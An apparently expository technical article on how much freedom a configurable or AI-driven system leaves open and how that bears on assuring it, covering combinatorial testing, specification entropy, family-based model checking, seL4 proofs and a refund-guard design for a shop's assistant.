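The pairwise sample missed only the fault that needs four options. The 3-way sample found every fault with about 0.5 percent of the variants, though it found the four-option fault partly by luck, since 3-way coverage guarantees only some combinations of four. Random samples did almost as well, probably because most of the faults broke many variants. The team had picked its 12 configurations largely for their popularity, and all 12 worked. Its developers defended this approach by arguing that a fault in a very popular option does far more harm than one in an option few people use.

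The constraints greatly affected the size of these samples. JHipster has 48 options. If they were unconstrained yes/no options, nine tests would cover all pairs, but the pairwise sample had 41 tests, probably mainly because many of the options are alternatives, such as the different databases.

Even testing all 26,256 variants may have missed some faults, because the tests that JHipster generates for its applications ran only about 45 percent of the lines of Java code on average.

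### Interaction strength and the size of the space

These results count against using the size of the configuration space to predict how much testing a system needs. Going from 10 unconstrained yes/no options to 15,000 multiplies the bits left open by 1,500 but only triples the number of pairwise tests, from six to 18. In JHipster, each step from 2-way to 3-way to 4-way coverage also roughly tripled the number of tests, although the configuration space stayed the same. Interaction strength, the number of factors that must interact to cause a failure, is therefore a better predictor of test effort than the number of configurations.

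However, interaction strength depends on a system's faults, so it doesn't measure what builders leave open. Two systems with identical options can have very different faults. If version B checks the 100-dollar limit before adding the shipping, option a alone is enough to break the property. If it checks after the shipping but before the bonus, the failure needs both store credit and the bonus (c and d). Only test 4 in version B's array has both on.

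Kuhn and colleagues acknowledged in 2004 that testers can never know in advance what interaction strength a system's faults will have. They suggested looking at the history of similar software. If no known failure in a type of application has required more than four factors, testing every combination of five might be a sensible goal. The chosen strength is therefore an educated guess about undiscovered faults, and passing a t-way test set supports the property only as far as that guess is sound. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls 4-way to 6-way testing "effectively exhaustive" but says it cannot guarantee finding every defect.

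### What a covering array can miss

Even a strong array can miss failures that depend on the order of events. The 2004 study mentions the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft, where a complex series of events left critical processes waiting on each other. It says the method may work less well for this kind of software. An array of version C's settings might not reveal the two 60-dollar refunds on one item, because the problem appears only when one request follows another.

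A tester can also choose the wrong factors, or the wrong values for them. Most inputs have too many possible values to try, so testers divide the values into groups and assume the program treats every value in a group alike. Suppose an engineer tests version B with a 20-dollar item and a 150-dollar item, one on each side of the limit. With 8 dollars of shipping, the first refund comes to 28 dollars and the second goes to a supervisor, so both tests pass. The shipping fault appears only for items priced above 92 dollars and up to 100, so the engineer could run both items in all 20 configurations and still miss it.

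Finally, each test needs a reliable way to tell a pass from a failure, which testers call an oracle. The easiest is to see whether the program crashes. Engineers can also write checks into the code, and the 2010 guide reports that this approach found 80 to 90 percent of the errors in a smart-card application. For the 100-dollar property, the check compares the amount paid with the approval record. But if the property is that version C never misstates the returns policy, someone or something has to judge every answer. The array has the same number of rows for both properties, but each row takes much more work to check for the second.

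### Machine-learning systems

Two 2026 studies applied these ideas to machine-learning models. The factors were changes to the input that shouldn't change the correct answer, such as blur in a photograph or typing errors in a question.

*TESTIFAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) uses tests of one or two changes to predict a model's robustness, the share of inputs it still gets right, under three or four changes at once. It learns from the results for pairs instead of multiplying the results for single changes, because changes often interact. If they acted independently, three changes that individually left the model right on 90, 80 and 70 percent of inputs would together leave it right on 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50 percent.

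Three changes, each with six levels (one of which is no change), give 6³ = 216 settings. TestifAI measures the 91 settings that involve at most two changes, then trains a random forest, a prediction method that combines many decision trees, to estimate the other 125.

Arif and colleagues tried this on one language task and four image tasks, including reading handwritten digits and recognizing traffic signs. They report estimating aggregate robustness with an error below 7 percent, using 58 to 83 percent fewer model runs than testing all 216 settings would take. The error was larger for severe changes, reaching about 11 percentage points on one task when all three changes were strong. They acknowledge that the predictions can be wrong when three changes interact in a way that doesn't appear in any pair.

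Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, looked at individual requests instead of averages. They gave four models 1,500 questions about images, with five types of image damage and five types of text error at four strengths each. Each question had 20 image-only tests, 20 text-only tests and 400 joint tests, which produced 2.6 million responses in total. In one case, a model correctly answered "Black" when only the image was slightly blurred and when only the question had garbled characters, but answered "Brown" when both changes were made.

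For the two Qwen models, Wan and Wang looked at the questions that had passed the unchanged test and all 40 single-change tests. Less than 0.6 percent of the joint responses to these questions were wrong, but 26 to 29 percent of the questions failed at least one joint test. Of the questions that also passed all 25 joint tests at maximum strength, 11 to 14 percent failed at some other combination.

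Pairwise arrays did poorly in Wan and Wang's study. Wan and Wang treated the type and strength of the image damage and of the text error as four factors, which gives pairwise arrays of 25 tests. On average, the arrays found 53 to 57 percent of the Qwen questions that had a joint failure. Testing the strongest changes first found 65 to 68 percent in the same number of tests, and an order learned from other models' failures found about 80 percent. The arrays missed so many because the failures occurred at particular combinations of all four factors.

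Whether these are four-way failures depends on how the tester defines a factor. If the image is one factor and the question is another, with each version as a value, the same failures involve only two factors, but pairwise coverage then takes all 400 tests. Interaction strength is therefore well defined only once people agree on the factors.

The oracle was also less reliable than a failed build, because a language model graded every answer that didn't exactly match a reference. When the researchers reran the Qwen models' recorded failures, about 90 percent failed again, while fewer than 1 percent of comparable passing tests failed when rerun. They also reviewed 71 of the most fragile failures by hand and upheld 57. Grading errors and chance therefore account for some of the failures, but not for most of the gap.

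On this evidence, low-order interactions are often enough to estimate a model's average accuracy, but not to show that a particular request is safe. The models Wan and Wang tested are small by late-2026 standards, so larger models may fail at different rates. Neither study varied an agent's prompt, tools or memory, which can also interact. For version C, high average accuracy would be weak evidence for the 100-dollar property, because a single unapproved payment of 103 dollars violates it.

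## Measuring how much behavior a specification permits

Configuration counts and covering arrays both start from the options of an existing program. Much can also be undecided before the program is written, because its specification (the statement of what it must do) usually permits more than one behavior. Researchers in formal verification have several ways to measure how much a specification permits. Unlike a count of options, these measures account for what a system does over time.

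### Specifications as sets of behaviors

*SpecRL* (2026), a paper on generating specifications automatically, treats a specification as the set of input-output behaviors it allows. For a system that keeps running, a behavior is a trace, a record of the events at each step. Suppose an engineer tracks only one event for the refund assistant, a refund on a particular order, written r. At each step, r either happens or doesn't, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible ten-step traces.

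Suppose the shop is worried about customers who split a large refund into two small ones, so it adds a rule that the assistant must never pay two refunds in a row. The rule removes some traces from the allowed set and adds none. Engineers call such a change a refinement. One specification refines another if it allows only behaviors the other already allowed. A finished program that meets its specification also refines it.

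Refinement matters for assurance because any property that an engineer can check on one trace at a time carries over from a specification to its refinements. For example, if every trace that a specification allows respects the 100-dollar limit, so does every trace of every refinement, no matter how many programs refine the specification.

### Choices for the programmer and choices at run time

When a specification permits several outputs, the programmer may pick one, or the choice may stay open in the running system. For example, the rule "pay a refund only if the customer asks for one" allows three combinations at each step: no request and no refund, a request with a refund, and a request without a refund. Over two steps, it allows nine traces.

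A programmer writing a fully predictable program must make three yes/no decisions: whether to pay on a request at step 1, on a request at step 2 after one at step 1, and on a request at step 2 without one at step 1. There are therefore eight such programs, and each can produce only four traces, one for each sequence of requests. A program that flips a coin at every request also meets the specification, but it can produce all nine traces. It is nondeterministic, meaning that the same inputs can lead to different outputs.

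In *Counting Models of Linear-time Temporal Logic*, Finkbeiner and Torfah count traces and programs separately. They represent a program as a tree that branches on each possible input, with an output at each point. Counting traces can show how many errors a system allows, and counting trees shows "how much room for implementation choices is left".

The two numbers can differ greatly. Over ten steps, the refund rule allows 3¹⁰ = 59,049 traces, or about 16 bits. The number of predictable programs is 2¹⁰²³, or 1,023 bits, because the programmer can decide differently after every possible history of requests. Nearly all of this freedom is gone once someone has written the program. An engineer assuring one finished program cares about any random draws left in it, not how many other programs would have met the specification. Both kinds of freedom matter for version C because it still has its random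 draws after release.

### Reading two formulas

To count traces, a computer needs the specification in a formal language. The usual choice is linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". The time operators used here are G ("at every step from now on"), F ("at some step, now or later") and X ("at the next step"). An arrow means "if … then".

The rule against two refunds in a row is G(r → X¬r), which means that whenever there is a refund, the next step has none. The formula FG¬r means that from some step on there are no more refunds. There is no deadline, so refunds could continue for a thousand steps first.

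### Counting traces up to a bound

The number of traces with no two refunds in a row is easy to work out. Call the number of allowed n-step traces A(n). If the last step has no refund, the steps before it can be any allowed trace of n − 1 steps. If the last step has a refund, the step before it can't have one, and the rest can be any allowed trace of n − 2 steps. So

A(n) = A(n − 1) + A(n − 2)

with A(1) = 2 and A(2) = 3. The sequence runs 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34, 55, 89, 144. The rule therefore allows 144 of the 1,024 ten-step traces, or about 14 percent.

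Íncer Romeo, Lohstroh and colleagues (2018) propose this percentage as a measure in *A Metric for Linear Temporal Logic*. Their tool converts the formula to ordinary logic by giving each event a separate yes/no variable at each step, then runs a model counter like those used for configurations.

The result depends heavily on the bound. At 100 steps, the refund rule allows fewer than one trace in a billion, which is still about 9 × 10²⁰ traces. The share of traces that any rule of this kind allows shrinks toward zero as the traces get longer, so it is of little use for comparing rules on a system that runs indefinitely.

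### Growth rates

Asarin, Blockelet and colleagues, in *Asymptotic behaviour in temporal logic*, avoid this problem by measuring how fast the number of traces grows. They call the growth rate entropy and define it as

H = lim sup (1/n) log₂ A(n) as n → ∞

where A(n) is the number of different n-step beginnings that allowed infinite traces can have. (In the examples here, lim sup is just the ordinary limit.) H is the average number of bits left open at each step.

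To compute it, an engineer first draws the specification as a set of states. The refund rule needs two: "the last step had no refund" and "the last step had a refund". From the first state, the next step can go either way; from the second, it can only be a step without a refund. A matrix records the number of moves between each pair of states:

| From | To "no refund" | To "refund" |
|---|---|---|
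| "No refund" | 1 | 1 |
| "Refund" | 1 | 0 |

In the long run, each extra step multiplies the number of traces by the matrix's largest eigenvalue. Here that is the positive solution of x² = x + 1, or about 1.618. H is therefore log₂ 1.618 ≈ 0.694 bits per step, compared with 1 bit per step when there is no rule.

Entropy can distinguish between rules that permit the same share of traces. In the slides *Entropy and temporal specifications*, Asarin, Bockelet and colleagues (2016) consider a system with two facts, p and q, that vary freely, giving 2 bits of entropy per step. One rule requires p to hold at every step, and a much milder one only forbids p from failing 100 times in a row. An endless random run satisfies either rule with probability zero, but the entropy is 1 bit per step under the strict rule and more than 1.99 under the mild one.

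### Hausdorff dimension

Entropy also fails to capture some restrictions. Any ten steps could begin a trace that satisfies FG¬r, since the refunds could stop later. All 1,024 beginnings are therefore possible, and the entropy is 1, the same as with no rule.

*A Weakness Measure for GR(1) Formulae* (Cavezza, Alrajeh and György, 2018) instead uses Hausdorff dimension, a measure of size from fractal geometry. For a single yes/no event, the definition considers sets of beginnings, each at least n steps long, such that every allowed trace starts with one of them. A beginning of length ℓ has weight 2^(−αℓ), and the set is chosen to make the total weight as small as possible. The dimension is the value of α below which this smallest total goes to infinity as n grows, and above which it goes to zero. With no rule, the 2ⁿ beginnings of length n have a total weight of 2^((1−α)n), which switches from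 growing to shrinking at α = 1, so the dimension is 1.

Cavezza and colleagues compute the dimension from the specification's states. They find each group of states that an allowed trace can keep visiting forever, compute the entropy of the traces that never leave the group, and take the largest result. For FG¬r, the only such group is a single state with no refunds. Only one trace stays there, so the dimension is 0.

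| Rule | Formula | Ten-step beginnings | Entropy | Dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | true | 1,024 | 1 | 1 |
| Never two refunds in a row | G(r → X¬r) | 144 | 0.694 | 0.694 |
| Refunds eventually stop for good | FG¬r | 1,024 | 1 | 0 |
| After any step without a refund, no more refunds | G(¬r → X¬r) | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| No refunds at all | G¬r | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Dimension, unlike entropy, distinguishes FG¬r from no rule. Neither measure distinguishes the last two rows, although the last rule is strictly tighter. A plain count of traces does, but it depends on how the end of the ten steps is handled. Íncer Romeo and colleagues' tool evaluates a formula on those steps alone, so for FG¬r it would accept the 512 traces whose last step has no refund.

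None of these numbers measures how hard a rule is to check. G¬r, which forbids all refunds, and FG¬r, which requires refunds to stop eventually, both have dimension 0. A single refund violates G¬r, but no test could catch a violation of FG¬r, because the refunds might always stop later.

Dimension also fails to distinguish rules that require something to keep happening, such as "someone presses a lift button infinitely often", from having no rule. Cavezza and colleagues therefore add a second number, the dimension of the traces that such a rule excludes. In their lift example, requiring presses of any button and requiring presses of button 1 both have a dimension of 0.7925. The second number is 0.5 for any button and 0.695 for button 1, so the rule about button 1 excludes more.

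### What the measures are for and what they cost

None of these researchers set out to measure assurance difficulty. Cavezza and colleagues wanted to rank assumptions about a controller's environment by weakness, because a program that generates controllers should assume as little as possible. Under the usual method, one assumption is weaker than another only if the other logically implies it, so many pairs can't be ranked. For a protocol in which two devices share a connection, implication ranked 64 percent of the pairs of candidate assumptions, and the Cavezza measure ranked 89 percent. Brizzio, Sánchez and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Repair of Unrealisable LTL Specifications Guided by Model Counting*, used approximate trace counts to repair specifications that no program could meet, while keeping as many of the original behaviors as possible.

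Two of the groups did suggest a link to difficulty. Íncer Romeo and colleagues, who wanted to build systems from parts, believed that the size of the specification still to be met could indicate how complex the remaining work was. The 2016 slides subtract the entropy of a system's good runs from the entropy of all its runs, and list the difference, followed by three question marks, as a possible measure of how hard it is to steer the system into its specification.

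The refund assistant is a counterexample to the second idea, at least if "difficult" means difficult to enforce, because the rule with the larger gap is easier to enforce. Forbidding all refunds lowers the entropy by one bit per step, and the shop can enforce it by disconnecting the payment tool. Forbidding two refunds in a row lowers the entropy by only 0.306 bits per step, but enforcing it takes a program that remembers the previous step.

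The measures also take a long time to compute. Finkbeiner and Torfah's method for counting traces takes time proportional to the number of steps but double-exponential in the length of the formula, so it can grow like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ for a formula of length n. They expect this to be tolerable because specifications are usually short. For counting programs, the growth is triple-exponential, according to *The Complexity of Counting Models of Linear-time Temporal Logic* (Torfah and Zimmermann, 2014). For entropy and dimension, the slow part is building the states. Cavezza and colleagues needed 15 hours to score 158 sets of assumptions for an eight-device version of the protocol, which has 55 yes/no variables, and building the states took over 99 percent of that time.

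### A vocabulary of events, all weighted equally

Two engineers could get different scores for the same rule by choosing different events to record. If one engineer also records whether the assistant greets the customer at each step, the refund rule's entropy rises from 0.694 to 1.694 bits per step. Cavezza and colleagues divide entropy by its maximum, which is now 2 bits, so their score would rise from 0.694 to 0.847. The share of ten-step traces that the rule permits stays at 14 percent.

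Defining the events can also be harder than counting the traces. To measure a rule that version C must never misstate the returns policy, someone would first have to define "misstate" precisely enough for a program to detect misstatements.

The measures also give all traces equal weight. Íncer Romeo and colleagues acknowledge this and describe how to weight traces differently, but they leave the choice of weights to later work. That choice can change the result greatly. If each step independently has a 1 percent chance of a refund, a ten-step run has about a 99.9 percent chance of satisfying the rule against two refunds in a row. Equal weights give 14 percent.

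Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, describes a different approach that tests a specification against likely mistakes. The tester takes a correct input and output, changes the output, and checks whether the specification rejects it. The specification's completeness is the share of altered outputs it rejects. The tester also checks that the specification accepts the correct outputs, because one that rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score, as *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) points out. This approach measures how much a specification permits mistakes, rather than how much behavior it permits overall, and it covers only the mistakes the tester thought to include.

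### Loose but harmless, tight but wrong

In one of Lahiri's examples, a language model wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to be in both lists, with no repeats, and expert reviewers rated it "strong". But a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. The corrected version also requires every shared element to be in the result.

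For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the original specification allows five results: [], [2], [3], [2, 3] and [3, 2]. The corrected specification rules out the first three, which are wrong, and so removes 1.32 bits of freedom. The remaining bit is the order of the elements, which is harmless unless the user cares about order. The number of bits doesn't distinguish harmful freedom from harmless freedom.

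A tight specification can also allow the behavior it was meant to prevent. The rule against two refunds in a row removes 86 percent of the ten-step traces, but a customer can still collect two 60-dollar refunds on one item by waiting a step between them. A specification can also match a program exactly and still be wrong. *SpecRL* defines soundness and completeness relative to the program rather than to its intended behavior, so a specification copied from version B's faulty code could score perfectly and still allow the 103-dollar payment.

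In *Measuring What a Specification Determines*, Grynets, Kostetskyi and Lyashkevych (2026) tried to measure tightness without formal logic. They define a specification's determinacy as the agreement among all its conforming programs, and estimate it by giving the same task to several independent implementers. Their specification for moving a database from Oracle to PostgreSQL had 18 documents and about 62,000 tokens. Three language models translated 75 pieces of database code with and without the specification.

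The specification raised the share of output that loaded without errors from 72.0 to 97.3 percent. Agreement among the implementers rose only from 83.1 to 83.8 percent, far less than the variation between repeated runs. The implementers may already have shared industry conventions, in which case their agreement is weak evidence of what the specification settles. Agreement was also a poor guide to correctness. When the researchers compared the migrated data with a live Oracle database, 19 of 42 checks passed with the specification and 19 without it. One of the specification's rules made the migration worse when the implementers followed it.

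## Proving a property for every open choice at once

Testing covers open choices a sample at a time, but a proof can cover all of them at once, as with a limit check at the end of version B. This is the most serious objection to using a count of open choices to predict how hard a system is to assure, because the count hardly matters if engineers can usually find such a proof.

### One model for every variant

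Model checking proves properties automatically. An engineer describes the system as a set of states with transitions (possible moves) between them, and a program searches every reachable state for a violation. The obvious way to check a configurable system is to model and search each configuration, or variant, separately, but this repeats work wherever variants behave alike.

*Model Checking Lots of Systems* (Classen, Heymans and colleagues, 2010) introduced the featured transition system, which describes all the variants in one model. Each transition has a condition on the features, and only variants that meet the condition can make that transition. In the original version, a condition names a single feature, but later versions allow any formula over the features. Deleting the transitions that a given variant can't make leaves an ordinary model of that variant.

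Their example is a family of 12 drinks machines, some of which charge for drinks and some of which give them away. An ordinary search of the combined model would find a run in which the first customer pays and the second gets a free drink, although no machine in the family can do both. The search therefore has to keep track of which variants could have made every move so far. Cordy, Devroey and colleagues (2019), in *A Decade of Featured Transition Systems*, describe how:

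1. Start in the initial state with a formula that describes all valid variants.
2. For each transition out of the current state, join its condition to the formula with "and".
3. If no valid variant satisfies the new formula, drop that path.
4. If the new state violates the property, record the formula and the path. The formula describes variants that fail, and the path shows how.
5. If the search has reached this state before, continue only with the variants that hadn't reached it then.

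A complete search either proves the property for every variant or returns the exact set of variants that violate it.

Suppose version B adds the shipping, then checks the limit, then adds the bonus. A customer returns a 90-dollar item that cost 8 dollars to ship. The transition that adds the shipping has the condition a (the shipping refund is on), and the one that adds the bonus has the condition c ∧ d (store credit and its bonus are both on). The search follows these paths:

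| Path | Condition | Valid variants | Amount paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping, then bonus | a ∧ c ∧ d | 4 | $107.80 |
| Shipping, no bonus | a ∧ ¬(c ∧ d) | 12 | $98.00 |
| No shipping, then bonus | ¬a ∧ c ∧ d | 0 | Path dropped |
| No shipping, no bonus | ¬a ∧ ¬(c ∧ d) | 4 | $90.00 |

The amount is 98 or 90 dollars when the program checks the limit, so every refund passes. The search drops the third path because the vendor's rules allow store credit only with the shipping refund. On the first path the program pays more than 100 dollars without approval, so the model checker reports that the four variants with c and d on violate the property. The other 16 satisfy it, at least for this item. A full model would also vary the price and shipping cost.

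Each variant goes through four steps (shipping, limit check, bonus and payment), so checking all 20 separately takes 80 steps, while the combined search takes ten. Longer returns (b) and skipping the inspection (e) don't appear in any condition, so the search never separates variants because of them. A hundred more options like these would add 100 bits to the count of open choices but no steps to the search.

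### How much time the combined search saves

Classen and colleagues tried the method on the controller of a mine pump, which has to keep a shaft dry without setting off a methane explosion. With 64 variants, the combined search was on average 3.5 times, and at most seven times, faster than checking the variants one by one. With only four variants, the average gain was about 20 percent, and one property took longer to check than it did one variant at a time.

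Adding variants increased checking time much more for some properties than for others. For a property that every variant satisfied, going from four variants to 64 increased the time for one-by-one checking from 9 to 58 seconds, while the time for the combined search rose only from 5.6 to 8.2 seconds. For a property with many violations to report, the combined search time rose from 38 to 103 seconds.

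Combining the variants doesn't help if they all behave differently from the start, because the search then has to follow each one separately. It also has to check at every step whether any valid variant still satisfies the formula. Cordy and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the theoretical worst case worse than checking the variants one by one, although the combined search has tended to do better in experiments.

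Dimovski (2018), in *Abstract Family-based Model Checking using Modal Featured Transition Systems*, tested how many optional features a combined search of all variants could handle. The test used an artificial program in which each feature adds a different number to a variable. With 25 features, which give about 34 million variants, the combined search took 77 minutes. Checking the variants separately would have taken almost three years. With 26 features, the combined search hadn't finished after two hours.

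Dimovski then merged all the variants into one system that could do anything any of them could. Checking this system took 2.5 seconds for 25 features and 3.0 seconds for 26. The property was easy (a variable that starts at 0 must at some point be at least 0), but the combined search had performed poorly on the same property. If every run of the merged system satisfies a property, so does every run of every variant. But a violation may be a false alarm, because the merged system can mix variants within a single run, like a drinks machine that charges one customer and not the next.

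Merging works best when an engineer knows which options matter. Dimovski checked a lift controller with 512 variants and found that one property failed only in variants with a feature that keeps the doors open when the lift is overloaded. Merging the variants with this feature into one system and those without it into another made the check 14 times faster than the combined search. Across five properties the speedup ranged from 2.5 to 32 times, but Dimovski had to choose each merger by hand.

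The artificial program had 25 open bits both when the check took 77 minutes and when it took 2.5 seconds. The number of open bits therefore couldn't have predicted the difference, which came from finding a simplification that preserved the property.

*Long-Term Average Cost in Featured Transition Systems* (Olaechea, Fahrenberg and colleagues, 2016) extended the method to long-run averages, such as a system's energy use. Cordy and colleagues report that the combined search has less of an advantage for such problems because the quantities to compute differ between variants. In version B, one proof can show that many variants stay within the 100-dollar limit, but their average refunds may all be different.

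### Families of unlimited size

A proof can cover a family of systems even when there is no limit on their size. *Verification of Configurable SRA Systems* (Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues, 2026) studies control software that engineers configure by choosing how many components of each type to include and how to connect them. One of its cases is an Italian system that decides when maintenance workers may safely go onto a railway line. The number of legal configurations is unlimited, so the number of bits left open is infinite.

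The proof relies on an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that no step can make false. All components of the same type run the same program, so engineers show that a step by any one component preserves the invariant, whatever other components exist. Induction then extends this to any number of components acting in any order. If the invariant implies the safety property, the property holds in every legal configuration. For each new installation, engineers only need to check that the layout follows the configuration rules.

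Cimatti and colleagues proved 25 safety properties of the railway system this way. For the same family of configurations, all 25 took about eight minutes of computing time with their fastest method and more than four and a half hours with their slowest.

The researchers had to strengthen four of the 25 properties by hand because they were not invariants as they stood. Finding a suitable invariant is undecidable in general, meaning that no procedure can do it in every case. The proofs apply only to the model used for verification. Showing that the C code generated for the railway behaves the same way is future work.

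### A platform that runs any program

An operating system leaves even more open, because people can run programs on it that its builders have never seen. The best-known proofs about such a system are for seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, while drivers, file systems and applications run outside it with limited access. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts the kernel at 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions for a mainstream operating system.

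The central seL4 proof establishes that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows. Other proofs establish that the specification keeps programs apart. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, a program can't change data without authorization (integrity), interfere with other programs' access to resources (availability) or learn their information without authorization (confidentiality). *seL4 Enforces Integrity* gives upper bounds on what a program can write and on how its authority can change. These bounds hold whatever code the program contains, so nobody has to examine that code to establish them.

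Proving that seL4's 8,500 lines of C code matched the specification took 11 person-years. Heiser reports that the effort for this kind of proof grows with the square of the size of the specification. Doubling the specification therefore quadruples the work, but the number of programs that people might run doesn't affect it. Splitting a specification of size n into ten equal, independent parts would in theory cut the work to a tenth, since 10 × (n/10)² = n²/10. In practice, the parts would need extra specification to connect them, and seL4's functions depend on each other too much to split.

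The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the proofs. The hardware has to work correctly, and so do about 340 lines of assembly code (on Arm processors) and 1,200 lines of start-up code. Some devices can write to memory directly, bypassing the processor's memory protection, so drivers for these devices are an exception to "any program" and need their own proofs. The confidentiality proof also doesn't cover timing, so one program might still obtain another's secret by measuring how long an operation takes.

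The proofs also apply only to particular versions of the kernel. Heiser notes that they cover a single processor core, and the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists the real-time version as unfinished. Coverage is still growing. In 2026 the Foundation announced the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors, which completed the isolation proofs for that architecture.

Isolation doesn't make the programs themselves correct. If a payment program is authorized to instruct the bank, seL4 will let it pay 103 dollars, just as it would let it pay 99.

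### Why no checker can handle every program

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits what can be checked automatically before a program runs. It applies to properties of what a program computes, not how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

No checker can decide, for every program, whether it ever breaks the refund limit by paying more than 100 dollars without approval. Suppose one could. For any program P, we could disable P's payments and write a new program that runs P and then pays 103 dollars without approval. The new program would break the limit exactly when P finishes, so the checker could tell whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

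This doesn't conflict with the seL4 proofs. The kernel applies the same limits to every program, so the proofs don't require deciding which programs would respect the boundary.

Rice's theorem also allows proofs about particular programs, such as those by Cimatti and colleagues. Another way around the theorem is to give later programmers a language so restricted that engineers can check any program written in it.

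### Fixed, limited and full variability

Industrial safety standards already tie assurance requirements to how much freedom later programmers have. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety systems that rely on electronics and software, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process industries such as oil refining. They distinguish three kinds of language for programming a safety controller after it leaves the factory:

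| Kind of language | What the later programmer can do | Typical examples | Where the main software requirements are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed program | Set a few values, such as the pressure that triggers an alarm | Settings of a smart sensor | IEC 61511 |
| Limited variability | Combine ready-made functions from a library | Ladder diagrams, function block diagrams | IEC 61511 |
| Full variability | Write almost any program | C, Ada | IEC 61508, part 3 |

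With a fixed program language, the plant's engineers mainly have to show that they chose the right values and entered them correctly. With a limited variability language, they also have to specify, design, review and test the program they assemble, but they can rely on the supplier's evidence for the controller and its library. With a full variability language, they have to follow the general standard's complete software development process, which includes choosing a programming language and tools, following coding rules and testing individual modules. The standard recommends more demanding techniques where a failure would matter more.

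This is probably the clearest case of an established practice in which openness is a reason to require more evidence. But the requirements depend on the kind of freedom a language gives programmers, not the amount. A programmer can keep adding blocks to a function block diagram, so even a limited variability language allows an enormous number of programs. They are easier to assure because the supplier has restricted what each block can do and how blocks can connect. The categories are also based on the judgment of the engineers who wrote the standards, not on a measurement of how much work each kind of language requires.

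Version B's five options resemble a fixed program language. Version C's system prompt offers at least as much freedom as a full variability language, but its instructions lack the precise meaning of statements in C or Ada.

### What a fixed boundary can enforce

Defenders of counting can fairly reply that each of these proofs depends on something that doesn't vary, such as a check that all variants share, a small set of component types or a kernel. When the later choices can be almost anything, the fixed part has to enforce the property by itself. It can do so only if every relevant action passes through a fixed boundary where a program can recognize and stop forbidden actions. For any other property, the engineer still needs evidence about the open choices, and their number may matter.

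A guard at such a boundary can enforce the 100-dollar limit. Heiser describes a design in which untrusted components can communicate only through a trusted one, which can act as a firewall. A shop could run version C as an untrusted component and make the guard its only route to the bank. Heiser also gives a reference design for a shop's point-of-sale system, in which seL4 isolates each module. Most of the modules have fewer than 500 lines of code, and a refund guard could well be as small. Early work suggests that automatic tools can verify components of this size one at a time, because seL4 enforces the interfaces between them.

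The engineer would have to prove that the guard works, that nothing bypasses it and that version C can't forge an approval. The proof would hold even if some prompt could make the model produce almost any output. The guard could also add up the refunds on each item, which would catch the customer who asks for two refunds of 60 dollars, but the shop would first have to notice the problem and state the rule.

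No simple program at the boundary can check whether a refund is well judged. Suppose a customer writes that a 70-dollar vase arrived broken and attaches a blurry photograph. Whether version C should pay depends on the message, the photograph and perhaps the customer's history, and two experienced supervisors might disagree. The shop could use a second language model as the guard, but then someone would have to assure that model's judgment. The prompt, the memory and the range of possible messages all matter when assuring good judgment about refunds.

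The shop might still reasonably accept weaker evidence about version C's judgment if the guard also limits total refunds to 2,000 dollars a day, because mistaken payments then can't cost the shop more than that in a day. The cap doesn't help a customer whose vase did arrive broken and whose refund version C refuses, because the guard can only block payments.

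## Measuring in bits how far inputs determine outputs

When no fixed boundary can enforce a property, the engineer needs to know how much the open choices affect what the system does. Security researchers have a measure that counts the outputs that the inputs can produce. Counting the choices instead wouldn't show how much they matter, because a customer can send version C a very long message that affects only whether the refund goes ahead.

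### Influence

Newsome, McCamant and Song defined this measure, which they call quantitative influence. Lacombe and Bardin (2025), in *Attacker Control and Bug Prioritization*, describe it as the logarithm of the number of values a variable can take. For a program f and a set of inputs X,

influence = log₂ |{f(x) : x in X}|

where the bars mean "the number of different values in".

Suppose a program takes a 32-bit number and returns the remainder after dividing it by 4. The remainder can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3, so the input's influence on the output is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The other 30 bits of the input make no difference.

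Influence depends on which output the engineer looks at. In version A, a customer's inputs have 1 bit of influence over whether the program pays or sends the case to a supervisor. They have about 13.3 bits of influence over the amount it pays without approval, which can be any of the 10,000 values from 1 cent to 100 dollars.

Taint analysis is a cruder method that only tracks whether data from an input reaches a variable. If a program continues only when x is at least 0 and at most 0, data from the input still reaches x, but x can only be 0. Lacombe and Bardin compared methods on 251 cases, and in 24 of them taint analysis flagged a value that no input could change.

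### From a program to a count

Running a program on every input is rarely possible, so researchers usually work from a formula. Symbolic execution produces one by running the program with symbols in place of values and recording the condition at each branch. For the path on which version A pays, the formula is roughly "days ≤ 30 and price ≤ 100 and payment = price".

Projected model counting counts only the different values of chosen variables, in this case the output, and gives 4 for the remainder program. An ordinary model counter would give the wrong number here, 2³² or about 4.3 billion, because it counts every input together with its output. *CSB* (2026), which describes a counting tool for this kind of formula, writes the projected count as |Sol(F)↓S|, where Sol(F) is the set of assignments that satisfy the formula F, and ↓S means keeping only the variables in S.

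Early methods were slow. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (Phan, 2015) describes a 2010 method that needed N + 1 copies of a program to check that it had no more than N outputs. Phan's techniques cut the analysis time for some Linux kernel programs from hours to seconds.

Exact counting is still hard for large formulas, so many tools estimate the number of solutions. In *Constrained Counting and Sampling*, Meel (2017) developed a method that adds random conditions, each satisfied by about half of the solutions, until few enough solutions remain to list. If k solutions remain after m conditions, the total is about k × 2ᵐ. Meel reports handling formulas with up to a million variables, compared with a few hundred for earlier tools. Newer counters also accept more kinds of formula, such as those that mix discrete and continuous variables in *Approximate SMT Counting Beyond Discrete Domains* (2025).

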